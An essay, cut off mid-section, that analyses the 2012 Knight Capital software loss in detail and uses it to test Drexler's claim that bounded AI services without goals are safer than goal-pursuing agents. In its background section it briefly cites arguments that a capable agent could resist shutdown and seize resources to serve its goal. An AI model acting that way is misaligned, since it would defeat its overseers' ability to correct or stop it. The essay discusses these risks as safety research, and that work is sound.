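# The Knight Capital loss of 2012 as a catastrophic failure of automation that pursued no goal

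## Background: what Knight Capital did and what a bounded AI service is

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest stock-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million through a fault in its software. SMARS, its automated program for sending out share orders, had 212 small customer orders to fill that morning, but it sent millions of orders into the market over about 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, nearly all of them by mistake.

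The designers of SMARS gave it one narrow job and no aim beyond it. The case therefore bears on an idea from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. According to this idea, systems that pursue goals pose the gravest danger, and software confined to one limited task is comparatively safe.

The most detailed official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order setting out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Other accounts often give the loss as $440 million, and the difference seems to come mostly from what is counted. In an August 2012 filing quoted by Mondo Visione, the firm put its pre-tax loss at about $440 million and conceded "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business. *Knight Capital reports $389.9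 million loss on technology glitch* (2012) gives a later figure of $461.1 million, which includes related costs from the following weeks.

### How a firm like Knight trades

When someone buys shares through an online broker, the broker often passes the order to a larger firm with its own connections to the markets. In 2012 that firm was frequently Knight. US law classes such a firm as a broker-dealer, meaning that it trades on behalf of customers as a broker and with its own money as a dealer. When it trades as a dealer, it keeps the gain or bears the loss.

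Much of Knight's dealing was market making. A market maker stands ready to buy or sell a share and displays a price for each. It buys at the bid and sells at the offer, which is slightly higher, and it profits from the gap, called the spread. If the bid is $10.00 and the offer is $10.02, a market maker that buys 1,000 shares from one customer and sells them to another a moment later earns $20. A trader in a hurry who buys at the offer and sells at the bid loses two cents a share each time. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, the parent company's annual report for 2011, automated quantitative models carried out the vast majority of Knight's market making, with the firm's own capital at stake.

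Between buying the 1,000 shares and selling them, the market maker has a long position: it owns the shares, gains if the price rises and loses if it falls. A trader with a short position has sold shares it does not own, borrowed them to deliver to the buyer, and must later buy the same number back. The trader gains if the price has fallen by then and loses if it has risen. Losses on a short position have no limit, because a share price can keep rising, whereas a long position can lose no more than the trader paid for it. US rules therefore require a broker that sells short to have borrowed the shares, arranged to borrow them, or have reasonable grounds for believing that it can. The SEC found that Knight had met none of these conditions for the shares it sold short by accident on 1 August.

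A market maker that makes its money from the spread has little reason to keep large long or short positions. After 45 minutes, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. ("Net" means after offsetting purchases and sales of the same stock.) To close such positions, a firm has to sell the shares it is long and buy back the shares it is short, at whatever prices other people will then accept.

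SMARS was an order router, which is software that receives customers' orders to trade and sends them on to exchanges and other trading venues. The order it receives is called the parent order, and each order it sends to a venue to fill the parent is called a child order.

One parent order may need several child orders because the shares for sale at any moment are spread across several venues. Knight was connected to exchanges, electronic trading networks, private venues called dark pools and other broker-dealers, each of which has only a limited quantity available at a given price. For a parent order to buy 1,000 shares, the router might find 400 on one exchange, 350 on another and 250 in a dark pool, all at $10.02, and send a child order to each. Prices and quantities change within fractions of a second, so perhaps only 100 of the 350 are still there when the order arrives. The router then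 has 750 shares and must look elsewhere for the remaining 250.

The router has to keep a running count of the shares its child orders have obtained and stop once the total reaches the size of the parent order. On 1 August, SMARS processed some of its orders with code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, in which the count no longer worked. The 212 parent orders that went through this code led to some 4 million executions (completed trades), an average of nearly 19,000 per parent order.

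Errors at Knight could spread widely because so much trading passed through the firm. The SEC estimated that Knight's trading, for customers and for itself, made up about 10 percent of all trading in US listed shares throughout 2011 and 2012. SMARS alone accounted for about 1 percent or more, which suggests it handled roughly a tenth of the firm's trading. Knight claimed to rank first among securities firms in 2011 by number of shares traded in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. Its market-making unit traded an average of $19.5 billion of shares a day in June 2012, according to InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers*.

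Knight was smaller in money terms than those volumes suggest, because the spread on each trade is thin. It took in $1,404.5 million in 2011, about half of it from market making, and earned $187.1 million before tax. It had 1,418 employees early in 2012, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). That many people could not have handled a tenth of the American stock market by hand.

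### Agents, services and bounded tasks

Long before 2012, people who wrote about the future of AI worried about a different sort of accident, one involving agents. Here, an agent is a system that pursues goals in the world. It chooses its actions by the outcomes it expects from them, and tries something else when an action fails.

The worry is that a sufficiently capable agent would find means that its makers never intended. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) recalls a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in about 1990. A machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that an agent with almost any long-run goal will do better if it continues to exist, keeps its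 goal intact and gains more intelligence, technology and resources. So an agent with a harmless-sounding goal may still have a reason to prevent its owners from switching it off. An older strand of the worry comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that machines might learn to design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind, and wondered whether such a machine would be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

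Drexler, an engineer who wrote his report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this literature focused on the wrong thing. People value AI for what it can do for them, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and they care how good and reliable the result is and how hard it is to obtain. Drexler calls a task that a system performs for a client a service. The client may be a person or another piece of software, as when one program in a self-driving car recognises obstacles and another uses the result to steer. SMARS was a service by this definition, and its clients were the other parts of Knight's trading platform, which passed it their parent orders.

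No fixed list of services would amount to general intelligence, because people keep wanting new things. Drexler therefore treats the development of new services as a service too. Some systems would help work out what a user needs, others would design and train a system to provide it, and others would test the result and monitor it in use. He calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The collection as a whole has general ability, and no single system in it has to be able to do everything or have a goal that covers the whole world.

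Drexler counts stable agents with limited tasks among the useful things that a collection of AI services could produce. He thinks the world has no compelling need for the agent described in earlier literature, a single system that modifies itself, has general abilities and pursues open-ended goals. He also grants that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems.

In Drexler's usage, a bounded task is limited in scope and duration. In ordinary software development, it also comes with limited resources and limits on acceptable side effects. Software for self-driving cars, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. A bounded service is a system built to do one specified task within such limits. By contrast, Drexler uses an instruction to maximise the flow of money into a bank account as a warning. No amount of money completes that task, and almost anything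 in the world, from news reports to the power grid, could become a means to it.

His favourite example of a bounded service is language translation. A translation system takes in text in one language and returns text in another. It works in episodes, each of which ends when it has produced its output. Computer scientists would describe the system as a function from strings of characters to strings.

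Drexler chose translation partly because it separates how much a system knows from how much it is trying to do, which are easy to confuse. A good translator of chemistry papers needs some chemistry, and a good translator of novels needs some psychology and history, so developers have good reason to train the system on the widest range of material they can find. The extra knowledge improves the translations without enlarging the task. Drexler observes that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received, and he holds that this would remain true at any level of intelligence. Extra computers or protection against shutdown would not help it translate that sentence, and developers who train the system for speed and efficiency as well as quality would tend to remove any computation spent on seeking them. He therefore describes translation as a safe service,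 even a potentially superintelligent one.

SMARS had a similar structure. It took in parent orders, sent out smaller orders to fill them, and was supposed to stop work on each parent order once Knight had bought or sold the right number of shares. It contained far less knowledge than any translation system, yet it cost Knight hundreds of millions of dollars by mid-morning.

How much that matters depends on which safety claim is meant. A modest version is that bounded services will not do the things people fear from goal-pursuing agents, such as gathering resources for ends of their own or resisting shutdown. A comparative version is that a bounded service is less dangerous than an agent of equal ability. The boldest version is that bounded services are safe by construction, meaning that their design alone prevents serious harm, without relying on operators or outside checks. Drexler does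 not go that far, and a section of his report covers the "ample risks" that AI services would bring. But it is easy to infer from "this system has no dangerous goals" that "this system is not dangerous", and Knight's router is a good test of that inference. Does a destructive failure of a narrow system without goals count against the safety of bounded services, and if so, against which of these claims?

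## How old code sent millions of unintended orders

In its October 2013 order, the SEC traced the failure back nine years, to a function that Knight had stopped using but never deleted from its SMARS router.

### The retired function and its missing count

The function, which Knight called Power Peg, filled parent orders. A separate cumulative quantity function added up the shares from each execution, and Power Peg used that running total to determine when to stop.

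Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers that handled live orders. In 2012 it was still "present and callable", in the SEC's words, so an order with the right marker could start it. Programmers call such leftovers dead code. Dolfing (2019), in a case study for project managers, calls keeping it bad practice but common in large systems that firms maintain for years. One reason is that old code can be hard to remove without breaking something else. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, this was true at Knight, where programmers had written SMARS somewhat hastily and parts of Power Peg were tangled up with code that the firm still needed. That account draws on public sources and Knight insiders, and its writer admits to telling the story "second- or third-hand".

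In 2005 Knight moved the cumulative quantity function to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it in another application. The move disconnected Power Peg from its running total. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards, and the fault went unnoticed because nobody was using Power Peg. *The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a slightly different account from insiders, in which automated tests of Power Peg did fail during the 2005 changes and staff deleted the tests because the function was no longer in use.

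In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a commentary published the same week as the order, Varma ranks the missing retest as Knight's worst mistake. He would require testing for any code that stays in a system, whether or not anyone uses it. This is a good argument because the 2005 fault caused no harm or visible symptoms for seven years, so only a deliberate test of a function Knight had no plans to use would have exposed it.

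### What the missing count did to an order

The SEC described the code but did not publish it. The simplified sketch below follows that description for a parent order to buy 500 shares in lots of 100. The computer repeats the indented lines after "while" as long as the condition holds.

```
WITH THE COUNT

    filled = 0
    while filled < 500:
        send a child order to buy 100 shares
        filled = filled + shares bought

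WITHOUT THE COUNT

    filled = 0
    while filled < 500:
        send a child order to buy 100 shares
```

In the version with the count, each execution adds 100 to the total. The loop runs while the total is less than 500, so it ends after the fifth execution. The other version lacks the line that updates the total, so the total stays at zero however many shares the router buys, and the loop never ends.

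| Executions so far | Shares bought | Total with the count | Total without the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 (the loop ends) | 0 |
| 6 | 600 | | 0 |
| 18,900 | 1,890,000 | | 0 |

The faulty version still checks the 500-share limit before every child order, but it compares the limit with a number that never changes, so the loop never ends. Endless loops are among the most common programming errors and usually do nothing worse than freeze the screen, but in SMARS each pass through the loop sent a real order to the market.

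The last row of the table matches what happened to an average order on 1 August. The SEC's total of 397 million shares averages just under 100 per execution, close to the 100-share lots in the example. At that rate, a customer's order for 500 shares would have led Knight to buy about 1.9 million, nearly 3,800 times the number ordered. The customer would have needed only 500 of them, leaving Knight with the rest.

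Over 45 minutes, 18,900 executions per parent order come to seven a second, or nearly 1,500 a second for all 212 orders together. Another part of Knight's order-handling system had recorded the parent orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

### The eighth server

Power Peg was harmless until the New York Stock Exchange's new Retail Liquidity Program triggered it. The program let firms like Knight trade with small investors at prices a fraction of a cent better than those displayed publicly. For example, an investor facing an offer of $10.02 might have bought at $10.019. Fortune (2012) reported that the exchange wanted to win back trading it had lost to Knight and its competitors.

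The SEC approved the programme on 3 July 2012, and it was due to start on 1 August. Dolfing calls the schedule reckless even though he dates the approval to early June, which would have given Knight about a month more. Knight had some warning, though, because the exchange had proposed the programme in October 2011. The deadline can explain only part of the failure. Fortune quoted a complaint that the exchange had launched the programme all at once instead of starting with a few test stocks, as exchanges usually do, but it also noted that Knight's rivals did not seem to have had similar trouble.

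Knight wrote new code to let SMARS handle orders for the programme, and intended it to replace Power Peg in the router. Orders passing between Knight's systems carried flags, which are yes/no markers that tell the software which function to use. For the new function, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an engineer chose a disused flag because the message format had no room for a new one.

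The plan was sound as long as every server received the new code. Setting the flag to "yes" would then activate only the Retail Liquidity Program, because Power Peg had been deleted, but on a server with the old code it would still activate Power Peg. A new flag would probably have been safer, because the old code would have had no instruction attached to it.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the code to one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server and averted the event.

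One of the eight servers still had the old code, but for several days this made no visible difference, presumably because no orders were arriving with the flag set to "yes". According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight successfully tested the new function on one of its live servers before the launch. That server had the new code, so the test could show that the code worked but not that another server lacked it.

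### The morning of 1 August

The first sign of trouble came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent Knight orders that were eligible for the new programme and meant for pre-market trading. SMARS processed these orders, and from about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By the opening it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight employees. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, and its staff did not generally read them as they came in.

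The SEC attributes the e-mails to the faulty installation but notes that the orders behind them were not among the 212 that later ran out of control. It does not explain why these early orders produced an error message when the later ones set Power Peg running. Still, the e-mails were the best clue Knight would get all morning, because they named a function that no order should have been calling, on the day its replacement went into service. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterward.

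When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth passed orders with the flag set to "yes" to Power Peg and began sending child orders without stopping. By about 9:35, exchange officials were on the phone to Knight about odd price swings in dozens of stocks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to work out which system was responsible. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that they first suspected new trading algorithms and switched those off, before tracing the problem to SMARS through the logs.

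Knight's technology staff were now looking for a fault in a system that was still trading. In one of their attempts to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Programmers call this a rollback. When trouble follows an update, they return to the previous version, which they believe to be good. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), a web-operations engineer suggests that few people in the trade would be surprised by the decision.

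The rollback made things worse because the previous version still contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. Before the rollback, flagged orders went wrong only on the eighth server, but afterwards they went wrong on all eight. If SMARS distributed orders evenly, the proportion of new flagged orders that reached Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them. The old software had not caused this problem before because earlier orders had not carried the flag.

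It is unclear how much of the damage came from the rollback. The SEC gives no time for it and does not divide the 4 million executions between the eighth server and the other seven. The SEC's count of 212 orders is also hard to reconcile with the rollback. One passage describes them as orders that Knight had received before the market opened, for the auction that starts the trading day, while another says that the rollback caused additional incoming orders to activate Power Peg. The 212 may include some later orders, or the other servers may still have been working on early ones. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says that the problem sped up after the rollback and spread to nearly every stock, but the SEC's total of 154 stocks rules out that spread.

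Accounts also differ on when the trading stopped and who stopped it. The SEC's figure of 45 minutes would put the end at about 10:15, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that Knight shut down its own trading at that time. Dolfing writes that Knight's engineers shut down SMARS at 9:58, although he also repeats the 45-minute figure. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the exchange phoned several times and then decided to cut the firm off. The SEC's figure deserves the most weight because Knight cooperated with its investigation. If 9:58 were right, the same 4 million executions would have taken 28 minutes, at about eleven a second for each parent order instead of seven.

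### How far to trust the SEC's account

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the two sides never contested the facts in a hearing. In the press release accompanying the order, the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010 to make brokers control the risks of their direct connections to the markets. The SEC had to show that Knight broke that rule, which shaped what it included in the order.

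Varma thinks it shaped the SEC's order a good deal. The two mistakes he considers most serious, those of 2003 and 2005, came before the rule existed. He thinks the SEC may have found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million because a technician missed one server out of eight, and so added a long list of other failings, many of them unconvincing. He objects to the SEC's verdict on Knight's controls but accepts its account of how the code failed, which he repeats step by step.

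The Kitchen Soap post goes further and argues that nobody should read the order as an explanation of the accident. A regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules required, while an accident investigator tries to find out why each step seemed reasonable to the people who took it. American aviation has a separate body for each job, but electronic trading has only the regulator. The post lists things missing from the order, including why Knight moved the count in 2005, who was on the distribution list for the e-mails, and anything Knight's staff did well while looking for the fault.

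The SEC's order contains a partial answer to the first of these. Well after describing the 2005 change, in a passage about Knight's violations, the SEC mentions that Knight wanted the counting function for another application. The other gaps limit what anyone can conclude about the decisions of Knight's employees, but they matter less for understanding how the old code came to send the unintended orders. According to Slashdot, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal within two weeks of the loss, 14 months before the SEC's order, that a flawed upgrade had set an older trading system running.

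The SEC's press release says that the router sent more than 4 million orders, but its formal order against Knight describes millions of orders and more than 4 million executions. The number of orders and executions can differ because one child order can produce several executions if several sellers fill it, or none if the shares are already gone. The figure in the formal order is more precise.

### Claims from outside the record

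Popular retellings add details that the SEC never reported, and only some of these have a traceable source. The easiest to dismiss is the claim that Knight made 3.3 billion trades a day. It appears in a blog post by Seven (2014), in *Knightmare*, in Dolfing's case study and in a teaching case, Digital AI Finance's *Case 5*, none of which cites a source for it. Both the blog post and Dolfing's case study put Knight's daily trading at about $21 billion, which would make the average trade worth little more than six dollars. The claim would also mean about 140,000 trades a second over a trading day of six and a half hours, nearly a hundred times the rate of SMARS during the failure. The figure was probably a count of shares originally.

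Other reported rates are more believable. Nanex, a market data firm, found 39 to 40 money-losing trades a second in shares of the electricity company Exelon, according to the International Business Times in August 2012. Nanex's Eric Hunsader, quoted in Martens (2012), saw several stocks sustain more than 100 trades a second. These rates are plausible for the busiest stocks, since the SEC's totals imply an average of about ten executions a second in each of the 154 stocks. Slashdot, citing Bloomberg, says the old software multiplied trading volumes by a thousand, which is also plausible. The average parent order led to about 1.9 million shares of trading, so the original order would have been for about 1,900 shares, a plausible size for a small investor.

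Many retellings say that an installation script, a small program that copies software to a list of machines, failed to reach one server but reported success. An early version of this claim was a guess by SiliconANGLE (2013), which blamed "most likely horrible deployment scripts" nine days after the SEC published its order and pointed to comments on Reddit. *The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a detailed version, in which Knight's official process was manual but its operations staff had written a script to avoid missing a machine. One server was down for maintenance, and when the script could not connect to it, the script carried on without an error message. The server then came back into service with the old software. Voss repeats the claim that the script reported success next to a summary of the SEC's findings, and a reader could easily mistake it for one of them.

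The story that a technician ran a faulty script may be true, and it is consistent with the SEC's statement that a technician did not copy the code to one server. But nothing in the SEC's order supports the story, and its writer claims no first-hand knowledge. The account also has ten servers where the SEC has eight, and one run of the script on 27 July where the SEC describes an installation over successive days. Some retellings give a different date for the installation. Voss puts it on the day before the launch, and Digital AI Finance puts it on the morning of 1 August, several days after the work began.

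The claim that matters most to the argument about bounded services is that Power Peg was test software. Dolfing describes it as a test program that bought high and sold low to move prices, so that Knight could check its other algorithms in a controlled environment. Digital AI Finance also calls it old test code that lost money on purpose. But the only source Dolfing lists is the SEC's order, which includes none of this and describes Power Peg as a function that Knight had once used to fill parent orders.

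The idea goes back to Nanex, which analysed the trading data in the days after the loss and saw software repeatedly buying at the offer and selling at the bid. "We believe Knight accidentally released the test software", the firm wrote, in a text that Durden reprinted. On this theory, Knight had a program that tested its new market-making software in the laboratory by sending it waves of buy and sell orders, and somebody mistakenly included that program in the package for the live system. On 3 August, The Register (2012) wrote of an "ill-fated test run". In Computerwoche's *Software Testing Lessons Learned From Knight Capital Fiasco*, an anonymous technologist at a financial firm suggested a runaway test program as one possible cause.

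When the SEC named Power Peg the following year, retellers seem to have attached the older theory to the new name, though the two don't match. The program Nanex described was part of the new package and went live because Knight installed it, whereas Power Peg had been out of use for nine years and ran because the new package had failed to reach one server. *The Knight Capital Disaster* also contradicts the story that Power Peg was a test program. It describes Power Peg as an order type for market makers who traded by hand, which kept an order open at a fixed price and renewed it each time somebody traded against it, up to some very large total. In the SEC's description, Power Peg stopped at the size of the parent order, but in both versions it dealt with real orders.

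The missing count may explain Nanex's data. Knight had 212 parent orders in 154 stocks, so some stocks had more than one. If one customer wanted to buy a stock and another to sell it, two endless loops would have run side by side, one buying at the offer and the other selling at the bid. The SEC did not publish a list of the 212 orders, so this remains a guess.

The case supports different arguments depending on which account is right. If Nanex was right, a test program worked as designed but in the wrong place. The evidence favours the SEC's account, in which the router was doing the job Knight gave it, filling small orders for customers, but could no longer finish.

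## How large the harm was and in what sense it was catastrophic

The router's 4 million executions left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. Some press reports did not distinguish between the two. Advanced Trading's *Knight Capital's Surprise $7 Billion Bounty* repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Knight at one point "owned" nearly $7 billion in stocks, which seems to add the long and short positions together as if Knight had bought everything.

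Knight's long and short positions together largely protected it against movements of the market as a whole. If every share price had fallen by 1 percent, the firm would have lost $35 million on its long positions and gained $31.5 million on its short ones. Most of the loss of more than $400 million therefore had to come from the particular stocks Knight had traded and the effect of its own orders on their prices.

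### How the positions became a loss

Part of the loss came from the bid-ask spread. Nanex estimated that Knight lost about 15 cents on every pair of trades in Exelon, the International Business Times reported. If half of the 397 million shares Knight traded had been bought and half sold, with 15 cents lost for each share bought and another sold, the total would have been about $30 million, a fifteenth of the actual loss.

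Nanex had to guess from patterns which trades were Knight's to arrive at its figure, because public trading data gives the price and size of each trade but not the names of the parties. In the analysis that Durden reprinted, Nanex reasoned that Knight's own market-making software had taken the other side of the Exelon trades, in which case Knight lost nothing on them. Fortune guessed, the day after the accident, that Knight's system should only have been trading with itself and that the losses arose because other firms' computers joined in. The SEC's findings contradict Fortune's guess, since the router was working on real customer orders and sending them to outside venues. The totals for executions, shares and positions come from the SEC's investigation and the loss figures from Knight's accounts, but claims about second-by-second trading in a single stock are mostly guesswork.

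Knight probably lost far more by moving prices than by paying the spread. A buyer who takes all the shares on offer at one price has to pay more for the next ones. Businessweek reported, in a passage quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The Worst Trading Error of All Time* (2013), that Knight's software raised its price each time it bought, and that other firms were happy to sell to it. The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight's executions made up more than 20 percent of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of them, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight made up more than half of the volume.

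Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, studied the stocks in which Knight built up large positions. The ones it bought rose by about 4 percent during the failure, and the ones it sold fell by about 4 percent. Prices took a day to return to their earlier levels.

Suppose a stock starts at $20.00 and Knight's buying drives it up 4 percent to $20.80. If Knight buys at an even pace as the price rises, it pays about $20.40 on average. When the price returns to $20.00, Knight has lost 40 cents a share, about 2 percent. Two percent of $6.65 billion is $133 million. Even if Knight had made every trade at the worst price, a 4 percent reversal would account for only $266 million.

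The remainder may come from the stocks with the most extreme moves, but some of it was the cost of getting out quickly, because closing positions worth $6.65 billion pushes prices against the trader. According to *Getco Wins Knight With $2 Billion Sweetened Offer* (2012), a news report on the later sale of the company, Knight sold the shares to Goldman Sachs at a large discount. Such a discount compensates the bank for the risk it takes in reselling the shares.

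*All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012) cites unnamed CNBC sources who said that Goldman charged Knight $440 million for the transaction. Knight's first estimate of its entire loss was also $440 million, so the sources probably meant the difference between what Knight had paid for the positions and what it got for them, rather than a fee. Durden recalled that market guesses on 1 August put the loss at $150 million to $250 million. The final loss was about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion.

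### Why both $440 million and $460 million circulate

The lower figure, about $440 million, dates from 2 August, when Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the whole position, and most press reports used it. In its third-quarter results, released on 17 October, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported a trading loss of $457.6 million and $3.5 million in professional fees, for a total of $461.1 million. Most of the difference is an increase of about $17.6 million in the trading loss itself, presumably because the August figure was an estimate from the day after the accident. The SEC's "over $460 million" seems to include the fees, since the trading loss alone falls just short of that.

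The same results contain several larger and smaller numbers that are easy to confuse with the cost of the accident.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $440 million | Trading loss before tax, as Knight gave it on 2 August |
| $457.6 million | Trading loss before tax, as Knight gave it in October |
| $461.1 million | The October trading loss plus professional fees |
| $602.9 million | Knight's whole pre-tax loss for July to September, including a $143.0 million write-down of assets |
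| $389.9 million | Knight's loss for the quarter after a tax benefit |
| $764.3 million | The quarter's loss for ordinary shareholders, including $373.4 million for the terms of the rescue |

The largest of these figures, $764.3 million, comes from *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012), which attributes all of it to the software. Nearly half was an accounting entry. Knight's rescuers received the right to buy shares below the market price, and accounting rules treat that advantage as a payment to them, although Knight paid them no cash.

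### Effects on other traders

Much of Knight's loss went to other traders, because each time Knight overpaid for a share, the seller received more than the share would have fetched an hour earlier. A stock exchange can cancel such trades, but the New York Stock Exchange let most of them stand. According to The Trade, it reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled the morning's trades in six. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a small company whose shares rose from $3.50 to $14.76, as Channel 4's *US brokers Knight Capital lose 440m on zombie trading* reported.

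Knight maintained that the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients. This may be true of the customers behind the 212 parent orders, who had asked for shares and got them, but many other people were trading the same stocks that morning. The SEC noted that some of them received worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others better. An investor who bought a stock at the height of Knight's buying paid more than it traded for the next day.

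Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that the stocks in which Knight took large positions became "substantially more illiquid", meaning that trades in them cost more and moved the price further. Spreads (the gaps between buying and selling prices) recovered within a day, but large investors such as funds paid higher trading costs for more than a week. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that spreads also widened by as much as a third on options (contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price) on the affected stocks. Retkwa (2012), in *How the ETF Market Quickly Got Over Its “Knightmare”*, reported that spreads soared on the exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like a single share) that Knight supported, then narrowed just as quickly once other market makers stepped in.

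The brokerage Themis Trading, a critic of high-speed trading, disputed the view that Knight alone bore the cost of its mistake. It pointed out in *The Markets Are Totally Fine. Really* (2012) that Knight was one of only four designated market makers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, firms with a formal duty to keep trading orderly in particular stocks. Later research supports Themis's claim that others also bore costs, but most of the costs that researchers measured were gone within days.

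### What happened to the firm

Knight's shares closed at $10.33 on the day before the accident and fell to $2.58 two days later, a drop of 75 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Glitch to cost Knight $440 million* (2012). The trading loss equaled almost two and a half years of pre-tax profit at the 2011 rate and exceeded the $365 million of cash on Knight's books. Knight still owned more than it owed, since shareholders' equity (assets minus debts) had stood at $1.4 billion the previous September. But a broker also needs ready cash and customers who trust it to complete their trades.

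US rules also require a broker to hold a minimum of liquid assets, known as net capital. Knight said on 2 August that it fully complied with its capital requirements, while the SEC later found that the accident had caused "significant net capital problems". The two statements may refer to different times, because Knight had already sold the positions when it said it was in compliance.

On 6 August a group of investors kept Knight in business by putting in $400 million. In return they received preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary ones and which they could convert into about 267 million new ordinary shares at $1.50 each. By Wagner's account this amounted to a 73 percent stake in the firm, which left the previous owners with little more than a quarter.

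Customers returned unevenly. Two large brokerages resumed sending orders to Knight as soon as the rescue was public, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012), but Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that volume on Knight's dark pool fell by 44 percent in August. Knight calculated that without the accident and the accounting charges it would have made a third-quarter profit of $817,000, very little for a firm of its size.

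In December Knight agreed to merge with Getco, another electronic trading firm. Yousuf (2012), in *Knight's trading glitch*, puts the deal's value for Knight at $1.4 billion, although the headline of the news report on the sale gave $2 billion. Even the lower figure was more than Knight's value before the accident, which was about $1.1 billion judging by Businessweek's estimate that the $440 million loss was about 40 percent of it. But the rescue had more than tripled the number of shares, so $1.4 billion came to roughly $3.80 a share, little more than a third of the price before the accident. The two firms combined on 1 July 2013 as KCG Holdings. The SEC fined Knight $12 million that October, less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost.

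### Three scales of catastrophe

The SEC warned in its order that firms which fail to prevent or contain software malfunctions risk "potentially catastrophic consequences" for themselves, their customers and the marketplace. Writers on AI often use "catastrophic" for much larger harms, so it helps to separate three scales. A failure is ruinous to a firm if the firm cannot survive it on its own resources. It is damaging to a market if it harms people who had no dealings with the firm, or makes the market work badly for them. It is irreversible for a society if the society cannot recover and nobody outside is left to help. Human extinction is the clearest example of irreversible harm, but people who worry about goal-pursuing agents usually have in mind a permanent loss of human control to AI systems.

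Knight's accident was catastrophic on the first scale. The firm itself doubted that it could continue, and it survived only because other people paid. The harm to the market was real but modest, affecting about 150 stocks for a day and some investors' costs for a week or so. Mary Schapiro, the head of the SEC, took a similar view in a statement published two days after the accident (SEC, 2012). She called it the type of event that can worry investors, but described American markets as the most resilient in the world. The accident caused no harm on the third scale, because everything it damaged either recovered or had a replacement.

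The Knight case shows that a bounded service can fail catastrophically for a firm, and it offers some support for the same claim about a market. Any argument about a whole society would need other evidence, such as a reason to expect that similar faults could spread further or last longer.

### What limited the loss

The loss could have been larger. Popper (2012) put it at about $10 million a minute, and *Too Fast to Fail* (2015), an account of high-speed trading, concludes that at that rate Knight would have been insolvent within an hour. If the router had kept building positions at the same speed for the full six and a half hours of the trading day, they would have reached about $58 billion. A 7 percent loss on that would have been about $4 billion, nearly three times Knight's equity.

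A firm in this position can typically use a kill switch, as Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) explain in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, but people at Knight took more than half an hour to stop the program. If they had not stopped it, the trading would have continued until the closing bell.

Knight's owners could lose no more than the firm's capital, but the router kept sending orders regardless of whether the firm could cover the losses. Losses beyond that capital would have fallen on Knight's creditors and trading partners. Goldman and the investors who put up $400 million prevented this. They had money to spare because the accident had not harmed them much, and they expected to profit from helping. A disaster that struck every large financial firm at once would have left fewer such rescuers.

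The remaining limit was the number of affected orders, and this one did come partly from the design of SMARS. The router traded only in response to a parent order, so it could not open a position in a stock that no customer had asked to trade, which kept the failure to 154 stocks. But the number of affected orders, 212, depended on how many eligible orders customers sent and which servers received them, and a busier launch would have started more endless loops. The design also put no limit on the size of each position once the count had stopped working.

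## Whether the order router was pursuing a goal

Reports of the accident described the router as if it had aims. The trade news site Advisor.ca wrote that it sent millions of orders "when attempting to fill just 212 customer orders", and a university's summary of the SEC's findings called it "unable to recognize when orders had been filled". Whether a router can attempt anything depends on what counts as pursuing a goal. Loosely, a system pursues a goal if it chooses and adjusts its actions according to whether they bring about some outcome. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to define this exactly, and their definitions differ on whether simple machines qualify.

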